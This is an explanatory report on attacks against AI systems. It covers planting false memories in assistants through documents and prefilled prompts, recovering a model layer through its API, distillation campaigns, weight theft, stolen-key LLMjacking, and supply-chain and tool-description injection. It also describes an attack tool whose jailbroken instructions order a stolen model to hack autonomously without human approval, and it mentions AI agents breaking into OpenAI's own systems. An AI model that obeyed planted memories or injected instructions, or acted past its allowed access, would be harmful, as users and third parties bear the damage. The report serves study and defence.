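Assistants increasingly save facts about their users, such as a preference for short answers, and load the relevant ones into later conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could plant a false memory. The attacker could only alter a document that the user would ask the assistant to read, and had no access to the stored memories or the later conversation.

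The researchers used an automated search to find wording that would work with many documents and many false memories, so an attacker needs to run the search only once. They tested the wording on six models with 700 combinations of document and goal. Some goals were to influence what the assistant said, such as recommending a brand, and others were to influence what it did, such as uploading files to the attacker's server. The ranges below run from the most resistant model to the least.

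| Stage | Changing what it says | Changing what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant saves the false memory | 64.2–99.8% | 6.5–97.0% |
| System retrieves it for a related request | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Assistant follows it once retrieved | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| Whole attack, related request | 41.0–73.9% | 3.0–66.0% |
| Whole attack, unrelated request | 0–1.0% | 0–5.0% |

Models differed most at the first stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved memories that would change its actions, but when researchers planted such memories and the system retrieved them, it followed 60 percent. The attack also depends on the user returning to the subject of the false memory, since a memory about file uploads has almost no effect in a conversation about holidays.

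Warnings in the assistant's instructions helped some models much more than others, and they helped less once the attacker adapted. With an optimised warning, Kimi K2.6 saved false memories about what to say 6.2 percent of the time, down from 95.0 percent. When the researchers tuned the attack against that warning, the rate rose to 64.6 percent.

Other tests found the same weakness in different memory systems. In *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memories shifted 55 to 67 percent of responses across ten agents, which still got more than 91 percent of ordinary tasks right. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) found that all five memory systems they tested were susceptible, but to very different degrees. Some older figures deserve more caution. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that one well-known attack achieved its success rates of over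 70 percent on most datasets largely in idealised settings.

Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants as advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to make an assistant remember the company favourably. The companies were real businesses in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products. They typically hid the prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

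This takes almost no skill or money, because free tools generate the buttons. It may also get around defences that treat outside documents with suspicion, since the text arrives as if the user had typed it. Microsoft counted attempts but gave no success rate. It found the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some methods reported earlier no longer worked on its own Copilot.

A user who thinks to check the assistant's settings can undo the damage by deleting any memory they don't recognise, but a developer who discovers a backdoor from pretraining may have to retrain the model from scratch.

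## What does it cost to copy a model or steal its weights?

In 2024, researchers recovered one layer of a commercial language model for $4. Copying a model's behaviour takes far more work. Companies accused of this in 2026 allegedly sent between 150,000 and 151 million requests each, many through fake accounts. Nobody has published a price for stealing a leading model's weight files, and there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider doing it.

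"Model theft" often refers to three attacks that give the attacker different things. Attackers can recover a model's exact parameters through its public interface, but so far only a small part of them. Distillation gives them a new model that answers much like the original, and stealing the files gives them the original model.

### Recovering a layer through the public interface

A language model generates text by giving every token in its vocabulary a score and turning the scores into probabilities. It first summarizes the text so far as a list of *h* numbers, *g*, where *h* is the model's hidden width. The final layer then turns this summary into scores. The layer is a grid of numbers, *W*, with a row for each token and a column for each number in the summary, so the scores are *z* = *Wg*.

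The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096. Each output is a list of 32,000 scores, but every list is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns. In a toy model with three tokens and a hidden width of two, each output would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the outputs would lie on one plane. Two outputs that point in different directions are enough to determine the plane, so a third adds no information about it.

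In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact to estimate a model's width from its outputs. They sent random prompts and stacked the outputs in a matrix, *Q*. The rank of *Q*, which is the number of independent directions among the outputs, grows with each new output until it reaches the model's width, *h*, and then stops. Rounding errors blur the stopping point, so the researchers looked for a sudden drop in how much the outputs varied in each further direction. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, they estimated 2,047.

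The same outputs are almost enough to recover the layer itself. Factoring *Q* yields *WG*, where *G* is an unknown *h* × *h* grid that mixes the columns of *W*. An attacker cannot determine *G* from any number of outputs, because a model with the final layer *WG* and the summaries *G*⁻¹*g* would produce exactly the same scores.

Commercial interfaces didn't show customers every score. OpenAI's showed probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could work out every token's score by raising different tokens into the top five in turn. OpenAI gave them permission to try this on its models and confirmed the widths they found.

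| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Although the prices were low, recovering babbage's layer took up to 40 million queries, so a limit on queries could have been a bigger obstacle than the cost.

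OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them about the attack. The researchers had found it ten times cheaper when a customer could both adjust scores and see probabilities, so one fix they suggested was to forbid the combination. They also found a version that needs no probabilities, so hiding them makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Removing the score adjustment would stop every version they developed, but some customers use it to control what the model writes.

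The method works only on the last layer, where the step from summary to scores is a plain multiplication. Earlier layers include nonlinear steps, so their effects don't show up as a flat space in the outputs, and the researchers saw no obvious way around this. In LLaMA 7B, the last layer holds about 131 million numbers, roughly 2 percent of the model. Knowing them seems to have no immediate practical use, although the width is a clue to the model's total size.

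### Copying behaviour by distillation

Distilling a model means training another model on a large collection of its answers, which doesn't require access to its weights. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described campaigns by seven laboratories.

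| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
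| SenseTime | None | No count |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter to US lawmakers. Lawfare reports that the letter alleged 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures can't be added.

The laboratories reached Claude mainly through proxy services, businesses that resell access through networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The 16 million exchanges reported in February average fewer than 700 per account, which helps explain why individual accounts may not have looked unusual. Patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one skill, revealed the campaigns.

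The most valuable material is the model's reasoning, the steps it works through before answering, because it shows another model how to reach an answer. Providers therefore try to hide it. Anthropic describes one laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a much larger campaign, which spread the cost of finding them over many more requests.

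Some laboratories allegedly took the questions from their own customers. According to Anthropic, in one ten-day period Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, showed customers the answers as if its own Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the answers for training. The requests included live passwords and surveillance data that the customers did not know they were sending to an American company.

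A laboratory can also collect a model's outputs without querying the model. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors and that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company to collect other people's conversations. Banning a laboratory's accounts does not stop it from using conversations that someone else has already recorded. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers bought transcripts harder to stop than direct attacks.

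OpenAI and Google have complained of distillation too. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They allege, for instance, that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement" to it.

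### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic usually has more direct evidence of who sent requests than of whether a laboratory trained a particular model on the answers. It matched technical records from some accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. The evidence of training is more direct for SenseTime, which allegedly used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Outsiders can't check any of these records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

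The agencies' account contains at least one error. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek released R1 early that year.

The distillation accusation with the largest political consequences concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3, which DW describes as rivalling Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026).

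The first three laboratories had not officially responded by the day after Anthropic's February announcement, according to *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (Free Press Journal, 2026). The Chinese Ministry of Commerce answered the K3 accusation on July 27 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that the charges lacked any actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to be the result of copying.

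The dates give that last argument some support. Fable 5 was on public sale for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot released K3 on July 16, because Anthropic had withdrawn it for most of June. That is too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it could be enough to collect answers for the final stages of training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's earlier campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to Anthropic's September account, however, most of the customer requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus models, so the account lends little direct support to the claim about Fable.

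It is unclear what US law can do about distillation. A White House memo in April called it "unacceptable", but export controls restrict the transfer of goods and software. A former senior export official told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through its interface is not exporting it. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards is a crime regardless, but it is hard to prosecute across borders. US officials have threatened investigations and sanctions, and by September China was warning of countermeasures. *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration supports open models and has tried to keep them separate from the issue of distillation.

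### The price of the answers

At a hypothetical price of 5 cents per short exchange, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report would have cost $800,000, and Alibaba's 151 million about $7.6 million. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models date from 2023, so these figures give only a rough idea of what a leading model costs to train today.

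Distillation is cheap at 5 cents an exchange, but long programming tasks cost more because they use far more text than short questions. At 50 cents an exchange, Alibaba would have paid about $75 million, nearly as much as it cost to train GPT-4. The alleged distillers probably paid much less than the list price. According to the agencies, they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, and the proxy services often used stolen payment cards and API keys.

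The copier has to pay for queries as well as training. Alibaba allegedly used Claude's answers for fine-tuning, and a model must already be capable before it can learn much from fine-tuning. The copier therefore still pays for the earlier stages of training but saves on research and on producing good examples. The agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation.

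Nobody outside the AI labs knows how many exchanges a useful copy requires. Anthropic says its experiments produced significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. If so, blocking half of a large campaign's exchanges might still leave the copier with most of the benefit.

A distilled copy lacks the original's safeguards. Classifiers and account monitoring are separate software, so training on the model's answers can't reproduce them. The copy could learn to refuse dangerous requests only if the distiller collected refusals, which are useless for most of the distiller's purposes. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help with biological or hacking tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. The distiller can add new safeguards, but if the copy is released openly, anyone who downloads it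 can remove them.

The copy may also be worse in ways that benchmarks miss. Moonshot admitted that K3 had "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

Providers can also make the answers less useful to copiers. Claude now gives customers only a summary of its reasoning, and the US agencies advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could harm honest customers whom the provider wrongly suspects. Safeguards built for other purposes can also hinder copying. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because the safeguards against hacking spoiled the results, and that it switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which Zhipu judged less well protected.

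### Stealing the weight files

Someone who steals the weight files has the complete model, including whatever distillation would have failed to copy. RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to protect the weights against one of five categories of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
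|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
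| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights cut off from all outside networks except for production use, eight independent layers |

At SL2, insiders remain one of the biggest risks because the security measures aim to keep outsiders out. A disgruntled employee, or a criminal using an employee's computer, is already past many of them. SL3 therefore reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and makes it harder for those people to copy the files, while still letting them use the model.

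RAND's experts rated eight of the 38 ways of stealing weights as probably infeasible for amateurs, professionals and crime syndicates but feasible for states. SL4 is meant to stop an attacker who knows of many unreported software flaws, so its most important protections rely on hardware. One of these is confidential computing, which protects the weights even while the processor is using them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, but in 2024 it wasn't ready for this use.

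Strong defenses against one method of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. A laboratory might spend millions guarding its main servers but forget to protect a spare copy of the weights. Attackers' tools can also be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

Large files help defenders because they take longer to steal. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying the 2.8 terabytes of a model like Kimi K3 would take 32 days, and somebody might notice in that time. At 100 megabytes per second, it would take less than eight hours. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful, while others said they wouldn't work and would severely hamper legitimate use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that research know-how lacks this protection, because an employee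 can pass on some of it in a brief conversation.

The experts disagreed even more about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, has since called for a national effort to reach SL5, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A first version of a detailed SL5 standard now covers the measures that take longest, such as constructing suitable buildings and buying hardware.

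### What is known about laboratories' protection

Laboratories don't publicly state which of RAND's levels they meet, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker adds that researchers still sometimes keep weights on their own laptops, which would fall short of SL2. An old flaw on a personal computer can be enough to start a serious breach. In RAND's example, attackers breached the password manager LastPass through a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

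In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). The incident showed that a leading laboratory's internal defences can fail. Stored secrets are not weights, but a thief trying to reach the weights would look for passwords and keys.

RAND counts at least one leading model, and possibly a second, whose weights have permanently leaked. The models are Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Neither is a confirmed case of outsiders breaking into a laboratory to take the weights of a leading closed model. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said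 that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

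## How do attackers get in through stolen keys and exposed servers?

An attacker who has a working key, or finds an unprotected server, needs almost no knowledge of AI. They can use the owner's models as the owner would, at the owner's expense. In 2026 one reseller of stolen access charged customers about $60 a month and left a single victim with nearly $1 million in costs.

### Why a key is enough

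Anyone who holds a key can use the same models as its owner, up to the same spending limit. Attackers can use an unprotected server without a key.

Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* describes a case, investigated by the security company Fortinet, in which the thief needed only a working cloud identity, the account or key that a company such as Amazon or Google uses to identify who is renting its computers. The cloud provider's interface can't distinguish the thief's requests from the owner's.

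Most people who steal keys want the model to do what it does for any paying customer, so they have no refusals to overcome. A thief who wants forbidden output still has to jailbreak the model. The crudest form of the theft doesn't require a key. Some people talk a company's customer-support chatbot into writing code for them, as The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) explains.

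Most of the evidence on this route comes from companies that sell security products and benefit from alarming numbers. The most useful accounts come from companies that explain how they reached their findings, as the cloud security company Sysdig did in 2024, and from victims with nothing to sell, such as the AI safety research organisation METR (2026).

### From a leaked key to a bill

Suppose an engineer at the company with the email assistant accidentally publishes a cloud key along with some code. An attacker finds the key and checks what it can do, usually with a request too small to set off an alarm. The company's first chance to notice comes when the attacker goes beyond testing the key.

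Attackers also trick users into handing over their access tokens. According to The Hacker News, one group that Google tracks set up a page that looked like an application portal. The group sent visitors from there to the real AI service and asked them to copy back a block of text that contained their token. The token represented a login the user had already completed, so the group didn't need the password or the second login step.

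In the Fortinet case, the leaked key had full administrator rights and never expired. The attacker used it to create a new user, subscribed that user to AI models through Amazon's marketplace, and began running them. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that several victims in Google's investigations had never switched on the AI services that attackers used at their expense. A company that rents cloud computers can therefore be a victim of LLMjacking even if it doesn't use AI.

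Some attackers go on to other systems, which may harm the victim more than the AI bill does. The Hacker News reports that they have looked for more credentials by copying private code and searching it for passwords, querying databases, and using one account's permissions to create temporary credentials for a more powerful one.

A defender can watch for new users, new model subscriptions and sudden spending, but each of these can be innocent. Red Sky Alliance advises treating an account's first use of an AI service as suspicious only when something else is odd too, such as an unfamiliar network address. Amazon's standard log records that somebody called a model, but not what they asked. Customers have to switch on a second log to record the prompts. Sysdig found that some attackers checked whether this second log was on and avoided accounts where it was. Other attackers later switched it off.

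A stolen key can go unnoticed for weeks. Attackers stole one of METR's keys in March 2026 and used it for three weeks. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the models' developer had supplied the credits free. There may therefore have been no invoice to alert anyone.

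AI providers sometimes notice the abuse first, because they can compare one customer's traffic with everyone else's. Okta, which sells login software, says some providers detect it, log affected users out and remove their payment cards to limit the damage.

### From one case to a market

In May 2024 Sysdig described the first documented case of what it named LLMjacking. Attackers broke into a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. They found cloud credentials there and tried to use them to run Anthropic's Claude models. Their script could test credentials for ten AI services.

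Sysdig also found signs of a reverse proxy, a relay that lets many people use a pool of accounts without seeing the credentials. Someone who only wanted free answers would have little use for one, so Sysdig concluded that the attackers probably meant to sell access.

Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reported that attackers had begun switching on models that victims hadn't enabled. Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests to Amazon's model service over several months, including 61,000 within three hours on one July day.

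The recorded prompts suggest that many of the users were not hardened criminals. About 95 percent of the prompts were for role-play, most of it sexual. One user appeared to be a student at a Russian university, working on a project about chatbots. Sanctions and company policies had cut Russians off from many American services, which created demand for stolen access. But Sysdig could read prompts only from attackers who hadn't checked for logging, and more careful attackers may have wanted access for other purposes.

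By early 2026, attackers were selling access to AI systems through an organised marketplace. The security company Pillar Security named the campaign behind it Operation Bizarre Bazaar. According to Techzine, one set of machines searched the internet for exposed AI servers, a second tested what the first found, and the marketplace resold access to more than 30 AI providers through the chat services Discord and Telegram.

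The 35,000 "attack sessions" for which the campaign is best known were visits to Pillar's honeypots, decoy servers that record what visitors try to do, so the figure is not a count of victims. Not all the visits came from the marketplace's suppliers. By the end of January, a separate actor looking for a different kind of server accounted for 60 percent of the traffic.

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google, 2026), published in November, draws on incidents that Google's security business, Mandiant, investigated. The victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Google saw some criminals specialise in getting into accounts while others run "LLM Mixers", Google's name for gateways that pool stolen access and resell it. Google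 expects criminals to start preferring this kind of theft to cryptojacking, the older practice of mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

The people who break into cloud accounts and sell the AI access need some knowledge of cloud computing, but not of AI. Their customers need neither, because an attacker can now buy compromised AI access, as Morin (2026) writes in *LLMjacking*.

### What buyers pay and what victims lose

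The marketplace in Operation Bizarre Bazaar sold access at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price. The reseller in Google's report offered an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate equivalent, according to Duggan's *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (2026).

That reseller sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, leaving one organisation with nearly $1 million in costs. It would have had to sell about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to pay that bill itself. Google says the reseller relied on stolen keys to make a profit. Buyers get a less reliable service because access can disappear when a victim cancels a key. The reseller had posted outage notices for its customers.

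A 50% discount matters little to someone whose attack needs $50 of queries, but much more to someone who wants millions of answers. Both may value having the account in somebody else's name.

Some figures for victims' losses are estimates and others are actual charges, so they are easy to confuse. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes one of the few bills with an exact amount, and Okta mentions another. The table lists both bills alongside the best-known estimates.

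| Amount | Period | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| $46,080 | One day | Sysdig's calculated maximum, May 2024 |
| Over $100,000 | One day | Sysdig's estimate for a more expensive model, September 2024 |
| Over $100,000 | One day | Charges Google observed in individual incidents, 2026 |
| Up to $1 million | Until the victim's access was cut off | Charges Google observed at some organisations, 2026 |
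| $82,314 | About two days | Bill to a small development company in Mexico, February 2026 |
| $25,000 | Not stated | Bill to a software architect |
| About $600,000 | Three weeks | Commercial value of METR's free credits, March 2026 |

Both of Sysdig's figures are estimates rather than actual bills. For the first, Sysdig assumed that an attacker used everything the victim's account allowed. Amazon's initial limit for Claude 2 was 500,000 tokens a minute, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, which comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. An attacker could do this in four of Amazon's regions at once, bringing the total to $46,080 a day. Sysdig then scaled the figure up for Claude 3 Opus, which cost more to run.

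In 2024 Sysdig calculated a maximum loss of over $100,000, and in 2026 Google saw actual charges of that size. Only Google's figure is evidence of what attackers did, but Sysdig's calculation shows that the maximum loss depends on the model's price, the account's limits and how long the theft lasts. A customer with higher limits than a new account could have lost more than Sysdig's maximum even in 2024.

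Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that the Mexican bill went to a team of three developers who normally spent about $180 a month. Two days of theft cost them as much as 38 years of ordinary use. The story relies on the team's own account, which one developer posted on Reddit. By early March the team had asked Google to reduce the bill, without success.

None of these figures gives a typical loss. Duggan points out that Google reported neither the number of victims nor a total, so its cases are only the large ones it chose to describe. Okta also mentions a loss of nearly $1 million, but this may well be one of Google's cases. Small losses probably go unreported, since someone who loses $200 to a stolen key is likely to just cancel it.

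Google recommends a spending cap to limit such losses. A $1,000 cap would have cut the Mexican team's loss to about 1 percent of the actual amount. But a thief who uses up the allowance also stops the owner's system from working. Sysdig warned that providers' usage limits can cause the same problem. A company whose customers depend on its assistant may have to choose between a large bill and an outage.

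### How many servers stand open?

Some attackers don't need a key because the owner has left a server open to the internet. Exposed servers include model servers that run without a password by default, test systems set up in a hurry, and gateways connected to a company's paid accounts. Many use the same kind of interface, so an attacker can look for them with one scanner, as Markovic (2026) explains in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*.

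Censys, a company that scans the internet and sells the results, found that the number of exposed AI tools had grown by more than 60 percent in nine months, according to Underhill's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (2026). But the number of tools that a stranger can use hasn't necessarily grown too.

Counts of exposed servers can differ widely depending on what the researchers decide to count:

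- A server may be reachable but still ask for a password. Some counts could include it and others leave it out.
- One survey may look for a single popular program, while another looks for every AI tool it can recognise. A scanner that learns to recognise more products will also find more servers, even if nobody has installed any.
- A home computer whose network address changes every week can appear many times in a survey that runs for months. A one-day survey would count it once.
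- Honeypots look like open servers because their owners designed them to.

Suppose a scan finds 10,000 addresses that respond like AI servers. If 3,000 of them ask for a password, 1,000 are duplicates and 500 are decoys, an attacker could use the other 5,500. A headline could accurately report 10,000 "exposed" servers or 5,500 "open" ones. To confirm that a server is usable, researchers would have to run something on it, and many avoid this because they don't have permission.

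The count is also a poor measure of how much there is to steal. A thief who gains access to a small free model on an office computer gets some processing time, whereas one who gains access to a gateway may be able to use the best commercial models on an account with a high spending limit.

Organisations can leave servers open without knowing it. In May 2026, two months after its key was stolen, METR saw attackers systematically probing its public systems. They tried to reach internal data through a connection point that METR had exposed by accident. The attempt failed, but METR considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

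### Why attackers want gateways

A gateway holds keys to several providers, so a thief who takes it over can switch providers whenever one blocks the account, until the company has replaced every key.

Gateways usually give employees substitute keys, often called virtual keys, so that nobody needs to see the real ones. This limits the damage from a leaked virtual key only if the gateway enforces the key's limits. Attackers used a flaw in LiteLLM, a popular gateway program, to turn virtual keys into administrator keys, according to Duggan's summary of Google's report. With that flaw, any low-level key could give an attacker access to all the others.

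Microsoft and the security company Wiz both reported active attacks on LiteLLM in the late summer of 2026. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who exploited gateways, collected credentials, set up ways to get back in and mined cryptocurrency. Wiz's honeypots, or decoy systems, recorded similar attempts to run commands, steal credentials and install mining software (eSecurity Planet, *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Honeypots can't show how often these methods succeed against real companies.

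Some attackers who capture a gateway full of AI keys use it to mine cryptocurrency. In July, Fadilpašić's *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (2026) reported this behaviour on gateways connected to Amazon's model service. A gateway is also an ordinary computer, and these attackers already know the mining business. Mining earns them money without having to find customers for stolen AI access.

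Companies that test AI systems also store many customers' keys together, because they need the keys to run the customers' models. Two of these companies had breaches in 2026. In May, hackers got into a cloud account at one of them, Braintrust, and compromised AI provider keys stored there. Braintrust urged customers to replace their keys, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*.

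In October an intruder obtained 29 keys from Comet through an unused user account. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* that the account had no administrator rights and couldn't open customers' workspaces. A flaw in Comet's software let the intruder get the keys anyway. Comet found out when an AI provider reported unusual activity.

Attackers also look for servers that connect models to tools. Many of these use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for letting a model work with files, databases and other software. The separate actor in Pillar's honeypot traffic was looking for MCP servers. An open MCP server can give a stranger the same tools as the model. If those tools can read a company's source code or run commands, the stranger may be able to reach the rest of the company's network, and Techzine notes that a single exposed server can be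 enough.

Resold access is hard to judge because the victim sees only that somebody has got in, not what they want. A buyer who wants role-play costs the victim money, but another buyer of the same access may be more interested in the files behind the model.

### Stolen models that run the attack

In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec caught an attack tool designed to use stolen models to decide what to do. According to Markovic, the tool's operators sent their full instructions to one of Symantec's honeypots (decoy servers), which they thought was an unprotected AI server.

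The instructions told the model to find new targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install mining software. They came with about 74 tools for these tasks. The instructions also told it to keep going for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval.

Running the tool on someone else's model gives the operators free computing and hides their identity. If a provider spots the attack, it bans the victim's account, and the operators can move on to another. At an assumed price of 5 cents a step, a full run of 100,000 steps would cost the model's owner $5,000.

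The operators also added a jailbreak that described password theft as routine software development and gave the model the role of a devoted companion for whom any refusal would be a betrayal. Anyone using an exposed open-weight model with its refusals already removed wouldn't need a jailbreak, but the tool was apparently meant to work with commercial models too.

The honeypot recorded the instructions without carrying them out. A day later it received a second request, from a different address, with a script for installing mining software that seemed intended for camera servers, and it didn't run that either. The case therefore shows what the operators wanted and how much they had built, but not whether the tool works. Many exposed servers probably run small models that would lose track of such a long task, so the operators would have to find one that could complete it.

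If they did, the tool would change what this route requires, because a capable stolen model could also supply the hacking skill for the next break-in, including the search for more keys. Until now, an attacker with a stolen key has mostly gained cheap answers or something to sell. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sugue that securing AI access would help protect others from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

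## What does it take to tamper with the software an AI system is built from?

Anyone with a free account can publish a malicious code package or agent skill, but they then have to get people to install it. An attacker who steals the credentials for a package that people already use can skip that step. In March 2026, users downloaded malicious versions of LiteLLM, the gateway program, more than 119,000 times within a few hours, often because their software fetched the newest version automatically.

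### What a system takes from strangers

The company with the email assistant wrote very little of the assistant's software. Its engineers installed packages, which are bundles of other people's code, from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Those packages depend on other packages, which are installed too. The company may also have downloaded a model, connected its agent to outside tool servers and installed skills, which are written instructions for a particular task, sometimes with scripts.

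| Component | Who can publish it | Typical checks | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New package | Anyone with an account | Outside researchers scan for malware | An account and a plausible project |
| New version of a popular package | Its maintainers | The same, plus controls on who can publish | A stolen credential or control of the release process |
| Model file | Anyone with an account on a sharing site | Malware scans | An account and a plausible model |
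| Tool server | Anyone who can run a server | Whatever the user decides to check | A tool that people want |
| Skill | Anyone with a marketplace account | Automated scans | An account and a plausible description |

PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), and relies on outside researchers to help find the malicious ones. Since the start of 2024, it has required publishers to have a second login step. This makes accounts harder to steal, but a criminal can still open a new one.

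A downloaded model can carry malicious code that runs when a program loads it, if the file format allows this, and its weights can contain a backdoor from poisoned training. OpenClaw, the project behind a popular AI agent, says the malware-scanning service VirusTotal checks files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by comparing their hashes with those of known files. A careful attacker can evade this check with almost no effort, since any change to a file changes its hash. A search for malicious code also cannot find a backdoor in the weights.

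A tool server sends the agent descriptions of its tools, which the model reads as text. A malicious owner can therefore attempt indirect prompt injection through the descriptions, and can also change the tools after the company has approved them. Servers with honest owners can have flaws too. In April 2026, OX Security reported that Anthropic's software kit for MCP, the common standard for tool servers, would run any command it received as the instruction for starting a server. To exploit this flaw through the LiteLLM gateway, an attacker first needed a valid key for the gateway.

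### Three attacks on popular packages

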